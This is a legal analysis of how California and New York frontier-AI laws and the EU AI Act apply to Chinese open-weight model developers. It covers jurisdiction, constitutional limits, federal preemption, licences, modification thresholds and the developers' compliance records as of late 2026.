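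Suppose that Moonshot passed both thresholds in 2027, released a new model's weights without the required documents, and faced a $7 million claim in New York. Moonshot could argue under *Japan Line* that Beijing might protest or retaliate against American companies, but that would probably not be enough under *Barclays*. The risk of several countries charging for the same thing is also smaller than it was for the shipping containers in *Japan Line*. A company can usually comply with disclosure rules in New York, the EU and China at the same time. Moonshot would have a stronger case if Chinese law barred it from giving New York the required information, but that is much less likely for a public transparency report than for confidential risk summaries.

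Moonshot would also struggle to rely on *Garamendi*, because no agreement between Washington and Beijing appears to cover what AI developers must disclose. The federal policy it could cite is the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of 11 December that seeks to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance". The order says state rules hold back American AI companies. A Chinese laboratory could hardly argue that fining it undermines that dominance, particularly when federal bodies have restricted some Chinese models. If the two governments agreed on common safety reporting, *Garamendi* would become a much better defence.

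How a state enforces its law could also matter. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon inheritance rule that led state judges to pass judgment on communist governments, even though no treaty or federal statute conflicted with it. The frontier laws do not mention China, but if New York pursued Chinese companies for missing reports and ignored the same violation by American companies, a defendant could argue that the state was conducting its own China policy. An attorney general's first case would therefore be safest if the state held American developers to the same standard.

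### The First Amendment

The First Amendment limits a state's power to force companies to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state has considerable freedom to require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about its services. A model's release date, its supported languages and the developer's contact details fit easily within that rule. A company's assessment of whether its model could help cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. A developer would argue that risk assessments are similar. The state could answer that risk assessments concern product safety, not political views.

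A company in China might be unable to raise this First Amendment objection. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A developer could argue that its situation is different because California would be compelling it to speak to Americans. An American subsidiary has rights of its own, but the laws place the duties on the company that trained the model. An American developer is therefore more likely to raise the objection. If a court then found the duty invalid for everyone, Chinese developers would benefit without bringing their own challenge.

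xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is already pursuing a related case. It challenged AB 2013, California's law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, and a federal trial judge refused to block the law. xAI appealed, and California told the Ninth Circuit that transparency for the public is an important governmental interest, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A decision on that appeal would be the closest guide yet to how courts will treat SB 53.

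### What the federal government has done

The December 2025 order does not cancel any state law. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that federal law normally displaces state law through a statute passed by Congress, and a president's preference is not enough. The order instead tells agencies to pressure the states. It directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue them and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. Agencies may also consider requiring states to agree not to enforce their AI laws while they receive other grants. If New York signed such an agreement covering the whole RAISE Act, it would have to stop enforcing the law against Chinese companies too.

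The part of the order most relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Congress has probably not given the commission, which mainly regulates communications networks, the power to adopt such a standard. The commission does not have to begin until the Commerce Department publishes its list, which was due on 11 March 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the department had missed the date, and according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), it had still not published the list in June. The list does not appear to have come out since.

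The Justice Department did create its task force on time, through the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). On 24 April it joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). The department based its claim on the Equal Protection Clause, which has little to do with safety reports. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on other states. Colorado has since repealed the law, but a federal proposal in July still targeted it, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

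In August the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Neither the Colorado case nor the Minnesota ruling decides how far a state can regulate a developer abroad. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

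### What Congress could change

Congress can forbid states from enforcing their AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a moratorium from a budget bill. Two drafts from 2026 would combine limits on state laws with new federal rules, but neither appears to have become law by early December.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A court would probably find that most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act falls within the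 ban, especially since the federal duties would cover the same risks, although California and New York could argue that a transparency report concerns a model's release rather than its development.

A Senate draft in September went further and would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the override covered frontier safety laws, the states would lose their power over both foreign and American developers.

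A federal law could reach some foreign developers that the states cannot. It could include a jurisdiction clause, as the statute in *Fuld* did, and would not be subject to the dormant Commerce Clause. If Congress overrode the state laws with a law that covered only American companies, Chinese developers would have no comparable duties under American law. Congress could also expressly authorise states to regulate frontier models, which would remove the Commerce Clause objections to their laws, but the states would still need personal jurisdiction over each developer.

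## When has an open-weight model been placed on the EU market?

The European Union has no close equivalent to the American limits on state power. The Commission can fine a model provider without first establishing that a court has jurisdiction over it, but the AI Act's duties apply only once the provider places a general-purpose model on the EU market. A Chinese developer very probably does this when it uploads weights that anyone may download and use anywhere. It can stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU, but the duties may then fall on a company that builds the model into a European product.

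### The test in the Act

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the market in the Union, whether they are based there or in another country. Three definitions in Article 3 complete the test:

- A provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge.
- Placing on the market means making the model available on the Union market for the first time.
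- Making available means supplying the model, paid or free, so that others can distribute or use it on the Union market. The supply must be part of a commercial activity.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these provisions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*, supports applying them to open weights because it lists direct download among the ways to place a model on the market, along with APIs, software libraries and physical copies.

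Article 2(1)(c) also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI system. This does not widen the Act's coverage of models, because a model is not an AI system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. If a consultancy in Shanghai used a Qwen model to write a report for a client in Milan, the consultancy might come under the rules for AI systems, but the report would not make Alibaba, Qwen's developer, the provider of a model in the EU.

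The word "first" in the definition affects which models already have to comply. According to training slides from DG GROW (2024), the Commission's department for industry, a company can place each individual physical product on the market only once. A machine built in 2026 to a 2020 design must therefore meet the 2026 rules. Copies of a model's weights are all identical, and the Commission treats the whole model as one product, so the first upload places it on the market and later downloads don't count as new placements.

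The European Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after the first large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so further training by the same developer doesn't create a new model either. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, before the duties began, so V3 and the later versions that DeepSeek built on it appear to have until 2 August 2027 to comply. V4 and Kimi K3 came out in 2026 after their own pre-training runs, so their developers get no extra time. If Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, the two count as one model, and Moonshot has to keep K3's documents up to date instead of writing new ones.

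### How the Commission treats uploads

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give examples of placing a model on the market. One is the first upload of a model to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". Another example concerns a company that develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by someone else. The developer is the provider, so the provider of Qwen4-35B-A3B is Alibaba and not Hugging Face. Hugging Face is not the model's importer or distributor either, because the Act defines those two roles only for AI systems. (Repositories have duties under other EU laws.)

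The list also includes some models that nobody outside the company can use. A developer places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models fall outside the Act. The rule could apply to a Chinese developer that ran an unreleased model behind its European service, for example to filter customers' requests. An unreleased model that only helped researchers in Hangzhou train its successor would be much harder to bring under the Act, which exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

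The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. The guidelines do not appear to have changed since 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) refers to guidelines on general-purpose models published on 18 July 2026, but it probably means the same document, because it describes the same 10^23 threshold and its date is exactly a year after the Commission's.

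### Does a worldwide upload reach the EU market?

A developer that uploads a model to Hugging Face offers the same files to everyone, so it could argue that it is not supplying the European market merely because Europeans can download them. The Commission's example does not settle this, because "on the Union market" could describe any repository that people in the EU can download from, or only one aimed specifically at them.

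The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". The Blue Guide's main criterion for online sales is whether the offer targets end users in the EU, according to CMS's *2022 Blue Guide*. Baker McKenzie's *Update of the content of the European Commission's Blue Guide* lists relevant facts, including whether the seller delivers to the EU, accepts payment from there and uses EU languages.

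The Court of Justice developed similar tests in two cases about websites. *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010) combined two disputes over travel bookings. In one, a German guest found an Austrian hotel online, stayed there and left without paying. The hotel sued him in Austria, and he replied that EU law let consumers insist on being sued in their own country if the business had directed its activities there. The Court held that the business must have shown that it wanted customers in Germany, and that having a website accessible there was not enough. Signs of this include an international type of business, a language or currency not normally used in the business's own country, telephone numbers with an international code, paid search advertising abroad and references to foreign customers.

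In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), sellers on eBay's British site offered cosmetics that L'Oréal had not meant for sale in Europe. The Court again held that an offer did not fall under EU trade mark law just because people in the EU could view it. But the text on vLex shows that a seller could not escape that law merely because the seller, the server or the goods were outside the EU, since this would undermine the rules. The Court gave particular weight to where the seller was willing to send the goods. Judges must decide case by case whether an offer targets consumers in a particular place, according to Osborne Clarke's discussion of the ruling, *But was it worth it?*

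A typical Chinese release shows several of these signs. The developer writes the model card in English and uploads the files to Hugging Face as well as to a Chinese repository. Alibaba advertised in 2025 that Qwen3 supported 119 languages and dialects, including most of the EU's official languages. The licence often makes clear where the developer is willing to "deliver". Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for Qwen4-35B-A3B, expressly grants worldwide rights, and the MIT licence, which DeepSeek uses for most releases, grants rights to anyone who obtains a copy.

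None of these signs points specifically to Europe. Software developers everywhere use English, and a worldwide licence covers Europe only because it covers everywhere. A developer could argue that it has done no more than the hotel would have done by simply putting up an English page. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), the Court required evidence of targeting even though a company's server abroad had sent data straight to a user's computer, which is technically what happens in a download. The evidence in that case was fairly specific because the data concerned English and Scottish football, and the company had sold access to betting firms that served British customers.

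The Commission can answer that the Act's definition does not mention targeting. The hotel case applied a rule about "directing" activities to a country. In *Pinckney v KDG Mediatech* (2013), which concerned copied recordings sold online by British companies, the Court refused to add the same requirement to a neighbouring rule that did not contain it. The EU's Market Surveillance Regulation also supports this reading. Its definition of making a product available, reproduced by Eurlexa (2024), is almost identical to the AI Act's, yet the EU added a separate provision on targeting for products "offered for sale" online. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems, not to models, and a free download is not an offer for sale.

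The developer could use the same comparison to argue the opposite. If the two laws use nearly the same words, "on the Union market" should mean the same in both, and the Blue Guide applies a targeting test to those words. The developer could also argue that the phrase must exclude some files that Europeans can download. Otherwise, a university library in Brazil would be supplying the EU with every downloadable file on its website.

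The Commission probably has the better case against a large developer, because it could win under either interpretation. A company that releases a multilingual model worldwide, promotes it internationally and permits its use everywhere has done more than post a file that Europeans might download. A developer would have a stronger case if it released its model only on a Chinese repository, with Chinese documentation, and had no European customers. The Court has not yet decided how the AI Act applies to downloads, so even the Commission's clearest example remains open to challenge.

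Such a China-only release could still reach Europe if someone else copied the files to Hugging Face. Under the Act, a provider must have both developed the model and supplied it in the EU. Neither the developer nor the person who copied the files would have done both, so the model might have no provider until someone built it into a product. California's law defines the developer by the training run alone, so the same copying would not raise this problem there.

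### Is a free release a commercial activity?

The definition covers free supply, but only in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that sells API access and gives the weights away could try to argue that only the API is part of its business and that the weights are a contribution to research.

The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Whether a supply is commercial depends on how regular it is, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities normally don't count, although a non-profit organisation can act commercially. According to MediaLaws, the Court took a similar approach to individual sellers in *L'Oréal v eBay*, treating sales as commercial if their volume and frequency went beyond private activity.

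On this approach, free weights are hard to separate from the developer's business. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot regularly release models under the same brand names as their paid services. Free weights attract developers who may later pay for the API, and Moonshot also asks for a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3. The definition does not require the commercial activity to take place in the EU, so a company that sold its service only in China would still be supplying its free weights in the course of a business.

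A developer that only uploads weights and earns nothing from them could find some support in the preambles to two EU laws for arguing that it is outside the AI Act altogether. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of software and connected devices, treats the supply of free and open-source software as non-commercial if the manufacturer does not monetise it. Under the AI Act's preamble, publishing a model in an open repository is not, in itself, monetisation.

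The AI Act's structure makes that argument weak. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties but keeps others, including the duty to have a copyright policy. That partial exemption would have little purpose if free releases were not on the market. The monetisation passage also concerns who gets the exemption, not who is a provider. But the Court has not ruled on the point, and a developer that releases only weights would be best placed to test it.

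Some releases are probably non-commercial. The Commission's first examples for its draft 10^23 threshold included smaller models trained by academic groups and research non-profits, but it later dropped those models as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A model can also fall outside the Act if its developer made it and put it into service solely for scientific research, but a developer whose licence allows commercial use could hardly rely on this exemption.

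Apertus, which two Swiss public universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released in 2025, is a borderline case. Its developers are public institutions from outside the EU, and they published the weights for anyone to use. But the telecoms company Swisscom was a partner in the project and offered the model to business customers. The universities could argue that they were doing research, while the Commission could argue that Swisscom's service provided the business-related context. The Apertus team avoided the dispute by designing the model to meet the AI Act's transparency duties. Alibaba's releases are not a borderline case, because they support a very large cloud business.

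### When the model arrives inside another product

Many Europeans will use a Chinese model through another company's product, without downloading the model themselves. Under the guidelines' section on models integrated into AI systems, whether such a model has been placed on the EU market depends on where the integrating company received it and what the developer allowed.

| How the model reaches the EU | When the Commission treats it as on the market | Provider of the model |
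|---|---|---|
| The developer uploads it for download in the EU | At the first upload | The developer |
| The developer first supplies it to a company in the EU, which builds it into a product | When that company receives the model | The developer |
| The developer supplies it only outside the EU, and a company there sells a product containing it in the EU | When the product reaches the EU | The developer |
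| The same, but the developer has clearly excluded the EU | When the product reaches the EU | The company that built the product |

Siemens, for example, has built Qwen into its software for managing products from design to disposal, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Siemens is based in Munich, so in the Commission's view Alibaba is the model's provider. Siemens may have separate duties for its software as the provider of an AI system.

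The rule for products from outside the EU matters most when a developer avoids Europe without forbidding use there. Suppose Moonshot licensed a new model privately to a software company in Texas and never uploaded the weights. If the Texan company sold its product in Spain, Moonshot would become the provider of a model on the EU market, even if it didn't know the product had Spanish customers. The Commission reasons that every general-purpose model used in the Union should comply with the Act.

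That result goes further than the Act's text. Under Article 3(3), a provider must both develop the model and place it on the market, and in this example the Texan company placed it on the market. Moonshot could argue that the Commission had made it responsible for a stranger's decision, much as New York would if it counted any use of a model in the state as "operating". The Commission would reply that Moonshot could easily have prevented this by excluding the EU in its contract.

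The text also fits poorly when the duties pass to the integrating company, which did not develop the model or have it developed and may know little about the training data it would have to summarise. The company could challenge the Commission's interpretation in court for that reason. If it won, a model whose developer had excluded the EU might have no provider there, and the Commission would have no one to enforce the rules for models against. The rules for AI systems would still apply to the product.

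### Licences that exclude the EU

To shift the duties, a developer must exclude distribution and use on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU.

Tencent's terms for Hunyuan-A13B, a language model it released in 2025, come close to what the guidelines require. They exclude the EU from the licence and prohibit using or distributing the model or its outputs there. If an American company sold in Germany a product based on the model, it would be acting without permission, and in the Commission's view that company, not Tencent, would be the model's provider in the EU.

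Meta's terms for Llama 4, also from 2025, give no licence rights in the multimodal models (those that process images as well as text) to individuals who live in the EU or companies whose principal place of business is there. But this restriction does not apply to end users of products that contain the models. An American company could therefore sell a product containing the models to Germans with Meta's permission. Because the terms do not exclude use on the Union market, Meta would probably remain the provider.

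Tencent and Meta can choose different terms for each release, so a company has to check the licence of the exact model it wants to use. A developer that relies on an exclusion could probably hold the Commission to its guidelines. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a case about competition fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its published rules of practice in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. The guidelines do not bind the Court, which could still decide that the Commission misread the Act.

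It is less clear whether a licence that excludes the EU is enough if people there can still download the files. The guidelines discuss exclusion only for models that a developer first supplies outside the Union market. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the Court considered where sellers would send their goods, and the same test would count against a developer that leaves its weights on Hugging Face for anyone in Paris to download. The Commission could reasonably conclude that such an upload was already a supply in the EU, whatever the licence allowed.

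The developer would have a much better defence if it also blocked downloads from EU internet addresses or used Hugging Face's approval step to refuse European users. Some people would get around the block with a VPN, but the developer would have made its choice of market clear. If the developer sold the same model to European customers through an API, however, those sales would place the model on the EU market even if its licence banned European use.

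A developer whose licence excludes EU users could be worse off than under an ordinary open licence if the Commission decided that the model was on the EU market anyway. The Act's relief for open-source models applies only if the licence lets anyone use the model, so the developer would have all the duties of a provider.

A European company that ignores the exclusion also takes a risk. Under the Act, putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. If a French bank downloaded Hunyuan-A13B despite the licence and built it into a system for its own staff, then under the guidelines the bank would be the model's provider. Tencent could also sue the bank for copyright infringement, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

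### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Fine-tuning a downloaded model does not normally make a company its provider. The Commission treats the company as the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it checks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

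Few companies would use enough compute to pass the threshold for a model as large as Kimi K3. The middle estimate for K3's training was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would be a third of that, or about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning K3 on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, passing the threshold would cost about $9 million. A company that sells coding tools might spend that much on reinforcement learning if its main product were built on K3.

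The threshold is much easier to reach for small models. For Qwen4-35B-A3B it would be about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $300,000. The Commission argues that a relative threshold treats large and small models alike, because a given change takes less compute in a smaller model.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The second threshold could be quite strict. For the small Qwen model, it would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate above, and a company could exceed it for under $50,000. Companies that build on Chinese models therefore benefit when the developer publishes its token count, or at least enough information for a reasonable estimate of the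 compute.

A new provider's duties normally cover only its own changes, so it must document the modification and the data it used. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. A company that spent $10 million retraining Kimi K3 would then have to notify the Commission and assess the new model's risks itself, even though Moonshot would remain the provider of the original.

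Some dangerous changes take too little compute to make the person who makes them a provider. Fine-tuning can remove much of an open model's safety training with far less than the threshold of a third of the original compute. The Commission explains that modifiers take on the duties for large modifications because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how these would change the risk. This suggests that it expects developers that release weights to foresee the effects of smaller modifications and take them into account.

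### The three release patterns

DeepSeek or Moonshot would very probably place a new model on the EU market just by uploading the weights to Hugging Face under its usual kind of licence, even if it had closed its paid service to Europeans. The same upload would probably not give a California court personal jurisdiction over the company. In the EU, the company could still argue that it did not target the EU and that a free release was not commercial. It could also add a real exclusion of the EU to its next licence, but that would not undo the release of weights already on the market.

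Neither argument works for a model that customers in the EU pay to use. The Commission includes supplying a model through an API or a chatbot among its examples of placing a model on the market, and taking payment from people in the EU shows both targeting and commercial activity. This covers closed models as well, so Alibaba has placed Qwen4-Max on the EU market if it offers the model to European customers. Selling access to one model does not automatically place a different, open model on the market, but it makes it very hard for the developer to deny that it serves the European market.

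A local presence changes little, because the Act applies in the same way to providers inside and outside the Union. Alibaba's data centre in Germany does not make it a provider. Running a model there for European customers would be further evidence that it supplies the model in the Union, but owning the data centre or selling unrelated cloud services from it would not. A separate company in the group does not become the provider merely by having a European address. The Commission would look for the company that developed the model, or had it developed, and released it under its own name. For Qwen, that is probably part of Alibaba's business in China.

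## What must foreign open-weight developers do under EU law, and what have they done?

A provider's duties under the AI Act depend mainly on the model's licence and on whether the model carries systemic risk. Alibaba has very few duties for its small Qwen4-35B-A3B, while Moonshot probably has all of them for Kimi K3. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is so close to the compute threshold for systemic risk that DeepSeek could have very few duties or all of them. None of the three companies has signed the EU's code of practice for model providers, and only DeepSeek appears to have published a summary of its training data.

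### The duties

Article 53 requires a provider to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give the AI Office that documentation on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires a non-EU provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market there.

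EU law lets copyright owners opt their work out of data mining, for example through a file on a website that instructs crawlers (programs that collect web pages). Under its copyright policy, the provider must identify these opt-outs and comply with them. According to the Act's preamble, this applies wherever the training took place, so a company that copied European newspapers to train a model in Hangzhou would have to comply even if Chinese law allowed the copying. However, the preamble is not binding and copyright law is normally territorial, so a developer could contest this in court.

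The training summary is meant to help copyright owners and others enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has fields for the size of the training data, the websites the provider crawled, and contact details for the provider and its representative.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
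|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

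The European Commission says the open-source exemptions exist partly because anyone can inspect the released weights and architecture. A release usually reveals much less about the training data, so the two duties that concern data still apply.

All the exemptions end if the model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider's notification must estimate that compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life.

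Some of these duties fit open-weight models poorly. The Commission's code of practice lets a provider stop protecting a model's weights from theft once it has published them. The duty to reduce risk continues, but the provider cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so it has to do most of its risk reduction before releasing the weights.

### What counts as open source

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It can require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. In the European Commission's view, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, requires a further licence above a certain number of users or requires separate commercial licences for specific uses. Safety restrictions are acceptable if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

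GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, would test that last rule. Its licence requires companies with revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review, according to Build Fast with AI's *Tencent Opens a 770B Model Under Apache 2.0* (2026). GLM-5.3 would probably lose the exemption because of this clause, even if Z.ai called it a safety measure, since a company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerously it will use a model.

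The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. Finally, it must not monetise the model. Monetising includes charging for a download, making users buy support before they can use the model, and offering the model only on a website that charges for access or shows paid advertisements.

A developer can sell API access to the same model and keep the exemption as long as the weights remain free and nobody has to buy the service. The Commission also allows premium versions with extra features. But a model that is available only as a service is not yet open source. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps before it published the weights. A developer that does this in the EU needs a representative from the first day of the service, even if the later release would qualify for the exemption.

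### The three developers' licences

DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone use, modify, sublicense and sell copies of the model. The only condition is that copies keep the copyright and permission notices, according to ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License*. The licence does not limit users or fields of use, so it clearly qualifies.

An older argument is that DeepSeek monetises its models through personal data. CSIS's *DeepSeek*, a 2025 analysis by an American think tank, found that the licence appeared to meet the Act's wording but that the company's broad rights over users' data might still defeat the exemption. The Commission's later guidelines weaken this argument. They treat data collection like monetisation when people must provide personal data to get or use the model. DeepSeek's chatbot collects such data, but people can download the weights and run them privately without giving DeepSeek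 any.

Compute is the greater uncertainty, because V4 Pro's pre-training alone comes very close to 10^25 FLOP. If later training pushed the total past that threshold, DeepSeek would lose the exemptions and have to fulfil every duty in the table.

**Alibaba.** Qwen4-35B-A3B's licence, Apache 2.0, also qualifies as free and open-source. It permits commercial use, modification and redistribution, and requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the licence, keep the notices and mark the files they changed. A user who sues over patents in the software loses the patent rights the licence grants, but this term protects everyone's use of the model and is unlikely to count as a forbidden restriction. Since the model was also trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, Alibaba needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content for it.

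The exemption applies to individual models rather than to companies. Qwen4-Max is closed, so if Alibaba offers it to European customers, Alibaba must prepare the documentation and appoint a representative for it, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 very probably fails the exemption's licence test. Its licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This is close to the Commission's examples of failing the test, which include restricting use above a certain scale and charging for such use. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* (2026) likewise concludes that models under this kind of dual licence lose the exemption. Moonshot could argue that almost everyone can use K3 freely, but the Act requires the licence to allow use and distribution and makes no exception for restrictions that apply only to large businesses.

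Moonshot therefore needs a representative and technical documentation for K3 even if the model's compute turns out to be below 10^25 FLOP. It also needs them for K3.1 Pro if that model's licence has a similar clause. Moonshot could regain the exemption for a smaller future model by switching to MIT or Apache 2.0.

### When nobody in the EU represents the developer

An authorised representative checks that the provider has written its technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. The AI Office can contact the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

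A foreign developer of a fully open model below the systemic-risk level does not need a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. This exemption covers Alibaba for Qwen4-35B-A3B. It may also cover DeepSeek for V4 Pro, even though DeepSeek also sells API access to Europeans. Both companies must still cooperate with the Commission, which may have to contact them in Hangzhou.

The exemption makes some sense, because a representative mainly looks after documentation that an open-source provider does not have to write. But the provider must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data. A French publisher that suspected Alibaba of ignoring its opt-out would have no local contact to ask about either.

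DeepSeek's existing EU representative for data protection does not fill this gap unless DeepSeek gives it a second mandate under the AI Act.

The AI Office may expect more providers to appoint representatives than the Act requires. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the August 2026 requests that the office expects providers to have appointed a representative. He founded a company that sells representative services, so he has an interest in this conclusion. A provider with a fully open model could answer such a request by citing the exemption.

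### Models from before August 2025

Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V3 all came out before 2 August 2025, so their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A missing summary for any of these models is therefore not yet a violation.

Even in 2027, the Commission will not require providers to retrain these models or make them "unlearn" data where that is impossible. If a developer no longer has some of the information about its training data, or could recover it only with disproportionate effort, it can disclose and justify the gap in its summary and copyright policy.

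### The compliance record

The table shows what was publicly known in early December 2026.

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Not on the list of signatories | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Training-data summary | One for V4, with low grades | None found | None found |
| Safety framework | Risk policy of December 2026 | None known | None known |
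| AI Act representative | None known; may be exempt for V4 | None known; needed for Qwen4-Max if offered in the EU | None known; needed for Kimi K3 |
| Systemic-risk notification | None known; V4 Pro is borderline | None known; Qwen4-Max probably needs one | None known; Kimi K3 probably needs one |

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list included no Chinese model developer.

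Refusing to sign the code does not break the law. Quinn Emanuel notes that Meta also said it would not sign. But the European Commission expects non-signatories to report how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that signs may get a lower fine if it later breaks the rules.

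A separate code from 2026 deals with labelling AI-generated content. It supports Article 50 of the Act, which covers chatbots, deepfakes and other AI systems and does not exempt open-source ones. Huxiu reported in August that about 190 organisations had signed this code but China's model developers had not. Lenovo was the only Chinese signatory it named. Absence from this list is not evidence about the duties of model providers.

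The Act sets no parameter threshold for systemic risk, though the same article equates its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with roughly 70 billion parameters. A model that uses 70 billion parameters for every token passes 10^25 FLOP only after about 24 trillion training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B has more than 70 billion parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was below the threshold.

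When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, could find only one training summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December, AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also had summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

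DeepSeek's summary for V4 received D+ for both transparency and usefulness. Only Midjourney's summary and Microsoft's for Phi-4 had lower transparency grades. MiniMax and Tencent received C+ for transparency and C for usefulness, about the same as many American companies. The tracker also lists 46 models that, by its assessment, need a summary but lack one, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

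Qwen and Kimi appear on neither list. Alibaba and Moonshot may still have published summaries, since AIAL found that providers often put them in obscure places, but a summary that specialists cannot find is of little use to a copyright owner. DeepSeek may also be missing a summary, because the tracker has no entry for V4.1 Flash. That model has almost twice as many parameters as V4 Flash, so it probably came from a new pre-training run and needs its own summary.

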